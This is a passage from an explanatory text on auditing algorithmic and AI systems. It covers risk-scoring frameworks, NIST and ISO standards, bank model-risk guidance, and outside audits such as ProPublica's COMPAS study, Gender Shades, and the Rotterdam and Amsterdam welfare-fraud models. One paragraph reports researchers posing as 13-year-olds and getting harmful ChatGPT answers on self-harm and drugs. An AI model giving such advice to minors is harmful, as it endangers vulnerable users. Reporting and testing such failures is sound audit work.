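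Risks can also occur together, which a list of separate scores would not reveal. The Federal Reserve's guidance advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, since several models may share data, assumptions or methods. For example, if three services each have a 10% chance per year of a $5 million loss, the total expected loss is $1.5 million a year whether or not their failures are linked. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1%, but if they always fail together because they run on one supplier's model, it is 10%.

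Most companies can reasonably use five-point scores to sort a long list of risks, provided the scales have written definitions. For the few risks that could do serious damage, an auditor should ask for the estimated probabilities and losses behind the ratings, and the reasons for those estimates.

### Auditing a system while the company is building it

An audit at the end of a project may come too late to change much. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own auditors follow an AI system through its development. Much of today's in-house practice goes back to this proposal. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies have long recorded in detail how they designed a product and what they thought might fail.

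Their method has five stages. In scoping, the auditors review the product's intended use and its possible effects on society, and compare them with the company's published principles. In mapping, they identify who is involved in building the system and who could be affected, and interview staff about how decisions get made. In the third stage, they collect the documents the development team should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses and limits, and record any missing document as a finding.

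Next, in the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, and rate the possible failures by likelihood and severity. They draw on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, draw up a repair plan and write a summary report. They can conclude that the company should not release the product.

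The researchers illustrated the method with imaginary cases, including a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. An auditor would want to know whose smiles the booth misses. Because the cases were imaginary, the paper makes a good argument for the procedure but doesn't provide evidence that companies using it cause less harm. The researchers also recognised that in-house auditors share their employer's interests and blind spots, and saw their work as a complement to outside audits.

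Raji and colleagues used a company's ethical principles as the audit criterion, and these are often broader than a risk limit. Principles such as fairness cover people who can't sue the company or switch to a competitor. But such principles are vague, so the auditors have to decide what would count as a breach, preferably before they see the test results.

### NIST's framework and its revision

Companies can take their audit criteria from a published framework instead of inventing their own. The best known in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the inventory of AI systems. "Map" means understanding what a system is for and whom it could affect,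 "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it.

An auditor can use the framework as a checklist and report which of its recommended outcomes the company has achieved. For the loan software, the auditor might find that the bank had mapped the effects on applicants but had never measured them. NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificates, and its framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. A company that says it follows the framework is therefore describing its method, and two companies that follow it equally well may accept very different levels of risk.

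The framework is also changing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from it. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies have called AI since an executive order in autumn 2026, but the framework also covers AI that does not outperform people. While the draft is open to comment, an audit report should say which version the auditor used.

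### What an ISO certificate covers

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. It must also compare its controls with the 38 listed in the standard and justify any it leaves out.

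A company seeking certification hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify anyone. The body's auditors first review the documents, then visit, interview staff and check a sample of the evidence. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Without such rules, a firm that had only audited factories or data centres could approve an AI management system whose risks it didn't understand. The company still chooses and pays the certifier, as with any commissioned audit.

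A management system certificate covers a company's procedures, not its models. The bank could obtain one even if its loan software selected women at 60% of the rate for men, as long as it had found the disparity, assigned it to someone and followed its own procedure. The certifier examines a sample of systems, which might not include the loan software. The ICO's high rating for South Wales Police had the same limitation.

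Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope, which may cover a single product line or office, and ask for test results on the system they care about. The certificate is still useful evidence that the company has a working management system, which makes it more likely to notice a fault and to have someone responsible for fixing it.

### Bank rules and the gap over generative AI

Banks have audited their mathematical models for longer than most companies have used AI, and their regulators have published guidance on good practice. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance replaced a version from 2011, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, how much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. For immaterial models, a bank may only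 need to identify and monitor them.

For more important models, validators check whether the design and assumptions make sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. Comparing outputs with outcomes is difficult for loan software because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The auditor can then check whether the bank studied the model's performance or just accepted the supplier's claims.

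An auditor cannot use the guidance to declare a bank compliant, because it contains no enforceable requirements. The regulators state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they may act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

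The regulators left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion article in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the risks themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is less dramatic than it looks, since hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, but a company that has lowered a risk score because it is insured should check that the policy covers AI.

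Companies seldom publish their in-house audits, so evidence about them comes mostly from regulators and people in the industry. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks to guide their use of AI, and that regulators should assess whether their own guidance was fit for the future. Quartz (2026), which reported her speech, added that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents that could work for hours without human intervention. Staff can hardly approve each of such an agent's outputs in advance, so the bank has to depend on limiting what the agent can do and on someone being able to stop it.

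The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with its framework for examiners, which deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. Its 16 components range from data governance and cybersecurity to testing and internal audit. Examiners are to treat AI as something that can worsen existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, and banks do not need a separate risk appetite for it. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could split the risks of one agent among several departments, none of which sees the total. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may ask about.

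This evidence covers what supervisors look for and what bankers report, but it does not show that the audits catch faults. It also comes from banking, one of the most closely supervised industries. A retailer or software company may have no examiner to check whether its internal auditors have ever reviewed its AI.

| Framework | What an auditor can conclude | What the conclusion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
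| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | The company has achieved some or all of the framework's recommended outcomes | Whether the company accepts too much risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system meets the standard, within the certificate's scope | Whether any particular model is accurate or fair |
| US bank model-risk guidance, 2026 | The bank's validation and oversight of its models are rigorous and effective | Generative and agentic AI |
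| OCC framework for examiners, 2026 | The bank's controls suit the consequences of a failure | Whether the bank complies with a binding standard, since the framework sets none |

### Risk to the company and risk to people

Critics object that risk-management audits check whether a system harms the company rather than whether it harms people. The bank guidance gives this objection some support, because it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under that definition, wrongly refusing a loan counts if the bank loses business or faces a lawsuit. If the applicant never finds out why, the refusal may cost the bank almost nothing, even though the applicant loses the chance to buy a house.

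Information about harm to people can also be lost as it moves up through a company. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft publication for NIST, recommends combining departments' risk registers into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that this lets an organisation express technology risks, including those from AI, in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". Directors need a way to compare an AI failure with a factory fire, and for a hospital or a charity, preventing harm to people is part of the mission. But when a bank records discrimination as reputational damage, its estimate of the risk depends on whether anyone is likely to hear about the discrimination.

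A company's risk management can cover harm to people outside the company as well as to the company itself. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems as separate categories. The first includes damage to a person's rights, safety or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and harm to democratic participation or access to education. The framework also advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider effects on individuals and society.

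This reply defeats the claim that a risk-management audit must ignore the public. It does not show that a given audit has taken the public into account, because both documents leave the company to decide how much harm is acceptable. That decision appears in the definitions of the impact scale and in the risk limit. In the loan example, the risk team gave discrimination an impact of 5 because of what it does to applicants. If the team had considered only the likely cost to the bank, it might have chosen 3. The software and its controls would be the same, but the audit would come out differently:

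| What the impact rating measures | Impact | Likelihood after controls | Residual score | Result with a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to applicants | 5 | 2 | 10 | Above the limit |
| Cost to the bank | 3 | 2 | 6 | Within the limit |
| Average of the two | 4 | 2 | 8 | Within the limit |

The average is the most deceptive of the three, since the bank can truthfully say that it considered harm to applicants. Using the higher of the two ratings would prevent a low cost to the bank from offsetting a serious harm to someone else. Raising the limit can have the same effect as the choice of scale. If the board raised it from 8 to 10, the software would pass even when rated on harm to applicants.

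A reader of a risk-management audit should therefore check what an impact of 5 means and who approved the limit before considering any score. In-house auditors can ask the same questions and tell the board that its scale leaves out the people whose applications the software refuses, but the directors decide whether to change the scale.

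## Testing a system from outside without the company's help

Journalists, academics and non-profit groups who want to know how a bank's software treats people can't read the bank's risk register. These outside auditors have to work with what they can observe, collect or persuade someone to give them, and decide which system is worth the effort.

### Choosing a target

Many outside audits begin because somebody notices something odd. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, often listed an American flight first even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount that American's president told Congress the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 a US regulator gave anyone the right to ask how such systems ordered flights.

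Ordinary users still provide leads, a practice that *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) examines. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing. Campaigning groups can also act for the people affected. Birhane and colleagues cite the American Civil Liberties Union, which won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities.

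One strange result can have many causes, so an auditor who receives a complaint has to find out whether it is part of a pattern. Auditors also choose targets based partly on what evidence they can get. ProPublica studied the COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Systems in places that release fewer records get less attention, so published audits are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

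### What each method can establish

To find out whether a trait affects a result, an auditor can submit paired inputs that differ only in that trait, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés. If the results differ consistently over many pairs, the cause is either the trait or something else suggested by the auditor's cue for it. A name, for example, can suggest age or social class as well as sex or race, so an auditor can easily blame the wrong trait. Invented applications may also look unlike real ones.

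A platform that personalises its content responds to a user's history as well as to a single request. Auditors can create automated accounts, often called sock puppets, and program each to behave like a particular kind of user. Sandvig and colleagues note that this lets auditors study subjects people are reluctant to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. The most common error is to assume that real users behave like these accounts. A platform may also detect the fake accounts and treat them differently. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit many people to run set searches and save the results, partly because automated accounts carried legal risks.

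Scraping means using a program to collect what a website displays. A journalist at The Atlantic counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix by requesting one web address after another. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers scraping useful for describing results, such as the proportion of search results that contain a certain term, and for comparing results between groups. Scraping can't establish why the results differ, and the program may receive different pages from those a logged-in user sees. Some companies offer an interface for requesting data, which is easier to use than scraping, but the auditor depends on the company to supply complete and reliable data.

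Users can also donate records of what a platform showed them. *Political advertising exposed* describes a Dutch project that recruited volunteers to gather data on political advertisements on Facebook during the 2021 elections. Donated data shows what real people saw, but volunteers are rarely typical of all users. If few poor people take part, the auditor may miss how the platform treats them. Software that records the screen is more reliable than a questionnaire because people misremember what they saw or give the answer they think is expected.

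Public-records requests work mainly for systems that governments use, and can show what officials bought and what they knew about it. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, asked agencies about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster. Many agencies never replied. Some sent contracts that required tests of the system, but then resisted releasing the results, calling them proprietary or confidential. An auditor who has only the contract may wrongly assume that somebody ran the tests.

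Interviews can establish what happens after the software produces its output, such as whether officials question it and how mistakes affect people. They are weak evidence of how often something happens, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. Interviewees also seldom know what part the software played, so their accounts are most useful alongside another method. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) lists both statistical methods and ethnography, the close study of people in their own setting, and says that the audit must be transparent and public.

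### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists tested the scores in 2016 without seeing the software.

The journalists used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Errors in names and dates caused false matches in about 3.75% of a random sample of 400. The journalists then checked who had faced a new charge within two years, excluding traffic tickets and other minor matters.

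Their main comparison covered 7,214 defendants and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk. The gap was even wider when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more, with these black defendants three times as likely to be wrongly rated high risk. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

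For scores predicting violent crime, the adjusted difference was 77%. Ten years later, the California committee's analysis misstated this figure as COMPAS predicting a 77% higher likelihood of reoffending for Black people. The figure is how much more likely they were to get a medium or high score for violence.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find its mistakes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people followed for less than two years, the journalists had dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The dataset therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also inflated the last row of the table. But it could not affect the 45% and 23%, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it made little difference to the rate at which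 reoffenders received low scores, so ProPublica's central finding still held.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Northpointe replied that its scores were unbiased because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Scores with this property are equally calibrated. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked this against ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS came close to equal calibration.

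Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers because they were measuring different things. Chouldechova showed how the measures are connected. Let *p* be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend. Let *V* be the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses by giving them a low-risk label. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − *M*) reoffenders as high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − *V*) ÷ *V* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false-alarm rate:

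false-alarm rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) ÷ *V*] × (1 − *M*)

If two groups have the same *V* and the same *M* but different base rates, their false-alarm rates have to differ. In the invented example below, half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. In the second column, a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, while in the third, both groups have the same error rates.

| | Group A | Group B, same meaning | Group B, same error rates |
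|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| High-risk labels | 500 | 300 | 460 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 17% | 40% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |

When a "high risk" label means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive it as those in the other group. Equalising the false-alarm rates removes that disadvantage, but then the label means a 60% chance of reoffending in one group and a 39% chance in the other.

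Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score is the same in both groups for reoffenders, and it is also the same in both groups for non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. Coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to risk scores that people assign without a computer.

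Given the proofs, the unequal error rates ProPublica found do not establish that Northpointe built the tool carelessly or gave black defendants extra points for their race. But a false alarm still harms someone who stays in jail because of it. Chouldechova concluded that balancing the error rates is worthwhile in some uses, even though a score would then mean different things for different groups. That argument is strongest where a high score leads to punishment. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, where a false alarm does less damage.

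The base rates measure new charges rather than new crimes, so some of the difference between them may come from policing, as with the Dutch police's crime forecasts. A calibrated score will reproduce any such difference. An auditor who calls a risk score fair or unfair should therefore say which measure they used and why it suits the decision, and publish the other measures too.

### Gender Shades and its re-test

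ProPublica had to wait to see whether defendants reoffended, but an auditor of software that classifies photographs can build a test with known answers. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin tone. They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

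The products misclassified no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Overall error rates had hidden this problem. Microsoft's was only 6.3%, because its product did well on everyone except darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named and on two it had not examined, Amazon and Kairos.

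| Company | Named in 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved substantially, while Amazon and Kairos did about as badly as the named companies had at first. This is good but not conclusive evidence that public naming prompted repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving as well. The re-test also used the same photographs, so a company could have done better on them without improving as much on other faces.

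The audit exposed a gap in official testing. According to *Outsider Oversight*, NIST had tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It had therefore missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

Companies can also use an outside auditor's method for their own purposes. Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under the American Civil Liberties Union's methodology, but this claim did not address the objection to how it had obtained its images.

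### Running Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Investigators visited some of them at home, where they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

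Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, investigated Rotterdam's model with the magazine WIRED. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the journalists obtained it. They sent records requests to governments across Europe, and after about a year of negotiation Rotterdam became the only city to give them its model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising it instead, but the code behind the charts accidentally contained the records, without names or postcodes. The process took nearly two years.

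Because they had the model and the data, the journalists could go beyond comparing scores and test the effect of a single entry. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Only that entry differed, so any change in the scores came from it. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Several of the 315 entries measured a person's Dutch, and poor Dutch made someone more than twice as likely to be placed in that group as good Dutch. Among Dutch welfare recipients, language is a close proxy for ethnicity.

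The journalists used the same method to separate causes that an outsider would normally confuse. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the journalists recorded everyone as having one child and changed nothing else, the factor was 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage came from other things they had in common, such as a past relationship. The journalists also interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations, and used what they learned to build realistic profiles. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

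The files showed how some of these faults arose. Age influenced the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Rotterdam's programmers had written a check for unequal treatment of different groups, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. By the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

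Although they could run the model, the Rotterdam journalists did not know which people had committed fraud, whereas ProPublica knew who had reoffended but couldn't see how COMPAS worked. Without that information, the Rotterdam journalists could not calculate false-alarm rates or check whether a score meant the same thing for men and women. If young people did commit more fraud, higher scores for them would partly reflect that. Changing one entry at a time also created some unlikely profiles, such as pensioners with small children. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

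According to the WIRED story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The journalists then measured the bias and published their findings, which Rotterdam accepted. The city said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests and agreed that Dutch-language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, but it would not share details of the replacement it was developing.

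### Auditing chatbots whose answers change

The Rotterdam journalists had a fixed copy of the model and could run it as often as they liked. Outside auditors of commercial chatbots don't have a fixed copy and may get a different answer each time they ask the same question.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists asked the assistants a shared set of news questions in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They also found missing, misleading or wrong sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

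The study is hard to dismiss because it was large and used professional journalists as graders. But the 45% figure can include accurate answers that cited the wrong source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for news audiences.

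The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, tested a narrower danger for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In a larger test, they collected 1,200 answers to 60 prompts and judged 53% of the answers harmful. The safeguards therefore often failed when researchers probed for dangerous advice, but the figure doesn't show how often they fail in a typical teenager's conversations.

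Asking each question many times was sensible. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary, and a small sample can easily miss an occasional failure, as in a test of a bank's controls.

Repeating prompts can also make a result look more precise than it is. With 1,200 unrelated answers, the margin of error on a figure of 53% would be about 3 percentage points. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If every prompt always produced the same kind of answer, the researchers would in effect have had 60 results, one per prompt, and the margin would be about 13 points. Adding new prompts would reduce the uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

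A later audit is also hard to compare with the first, because the company may have changed the product in between without renaming it. Suppose someone repeated the broadcasters' test today and found problems in only 20% of answers. The assistants might have become better at handling news, the new graders might have been more lenient, or the companies might have trained their models on the published questions.

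Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by saving every answer and publishing it with the date, the settings, the grading rules, and the model's version if they can find it. Other people can then regrade the same answers, much as Barenstein rechecked ProPublica's data. Regrading would test whether the original result was sound, but checking whether it still holds requires new answers, and it helps if the first auditors kept some of their questions secret for this.

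## Judging whether a system does more good than harm

Auditors can measure a system's error rate accurately without establishing whether anyone should use the system. A city could fix every fault that journalists found in Rotterdam's model and still face the objection that it should not give poor people suspicion scores at all. Compliance and risk-management audits usually take a system's purpose as given, while many civil-society auditors question that purpose and ask who benefits from the system and who is harmed by it.

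Hartmann and colleagues separate these broad studies, which they call impact evaluations or sociotechnical audits, from audits that look for one kind of harm, such as bias. A broad study examines how staff act on a system's output and what happens to a whole population once the system is in use.

### The steps

The auditor begins by listing everyone the system affects. For software that screens welfare applications, the list includes applicants, their children, caseworkers and taxpayers. It also includes people who never apply because they fear an investigation. These people are the easiest to miss because the system holds no data about them.

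Next, the auditor chooses what to compare the system with, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose caseworkers wrongly select 10% of applicants for investigation and the software wrongly selects 8%. The software is better than the caseworkers, but if a clearer application form would have cut the figure to 5%, the city should have changed the form instead of buying the software.

The auditor then measures benefits and harms, ideally over the same period and with a control group. A common mistake is to compare projected benefits with actual harms, or the reverse. Some harms, such as those from a delayed payment or a stranger searching the bathroom, are hard to quantify, so the auditor also needs to conduct interviews.

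Totals can hide who bears the harm. In this invented example, new software reduces the number of wrongful investigations by a fifth:

| | Applicants | Wrongly investigated before | Wrongly investigated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 120 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 280 (3%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 400 (4%) |

The auditor should also ask the people affected what they would accept, early enough for the answer to matter. They may accept the system only on certain conditions, or not at all. An auditor who can recommend only improvements has already decided that the system should exist, so rejecting the system has to remain a possible result. It helps to write down in advance which findings would lead to rejection.

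### Adding up or setting limits

An auditor can put benefits and harms on a common scale and compare the totals. This requires counting the harm of not using a system, such as a child left unprotected. But many small benefits can outweigh a severe harm to a few people. In the example above, an auditor using a simple count would approve the software because it saves 100 people from a wrongful investigation.

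The alternative is to treat some rights as limits that no total benefit can override. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such rights "trumps". An auditor taking this approach would ask whether the software discriminates unlawfully against migrants. If it does, sparing other people 170 investigations would not justify the discrimination.

Most rights allow some weighing against other interests. The ban on torture has no exceptions, but a government may interfere with private life if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim and the interference is necessary and proportionate. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague applied this test to SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying potential welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the system unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. *Applied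 and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency's system, cites the judgment as one of the main cases in this field.

Impact assessments combine the two approaches. The organisation that plans to use a system usually carries out the assessment itself before using the system, so the assessment lacks independence, as do most conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire as its algorithmic impact assessment. The score puts a system in one of four levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

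A human-rights impact assessment starts from the rights at stake. In the Dutch government's version, officials describe the system's purpose, data and use, then identify which rights it affects and how seriously. They have to consider whether the system would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would achieve it too, and whether the aim justifies the remaining interference. Even a large benefit is not enough if a less intrusive method would produce it. The AI Act will also require public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems.

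### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam completed a human-rights impact assessment, among other steps, for a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, describes how the project began in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to choose which applications to investigate, so that staff would investigate fewer people and find real errors more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

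The city chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect and limited it to 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out sex and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on the model, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city's data-protection officer, its personal-data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

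The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, had up to 15 members, including recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop. The council considered processing applicants' data in this way disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth and to the lack of transparency and democratic control, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on, which changed the system's design but did not address the council's objection to the project as a whole.

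The first test went badly. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later calculated four measures of fairness for this first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 14% | 18% |
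| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, the same model was biased against Dutch applicants.

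The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers showed a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed the weight of past cases in training. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had not needed it. It did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two large groups could leave a smaller one, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

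In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse also found that the number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

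The city's account of the pilot is more favourable than Lighthouse's. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published its code and data, but its figures still depend on the city, which ran the journalists' tests on confidential records and returned only totals. Lighthouse also reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, nobody knows how the caseworkers would have judged the same applications.

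The model flagged people too readily because more than half of the past cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. This fault looked repairable, since raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the number of investigations, but the new bias had no such simple fix.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

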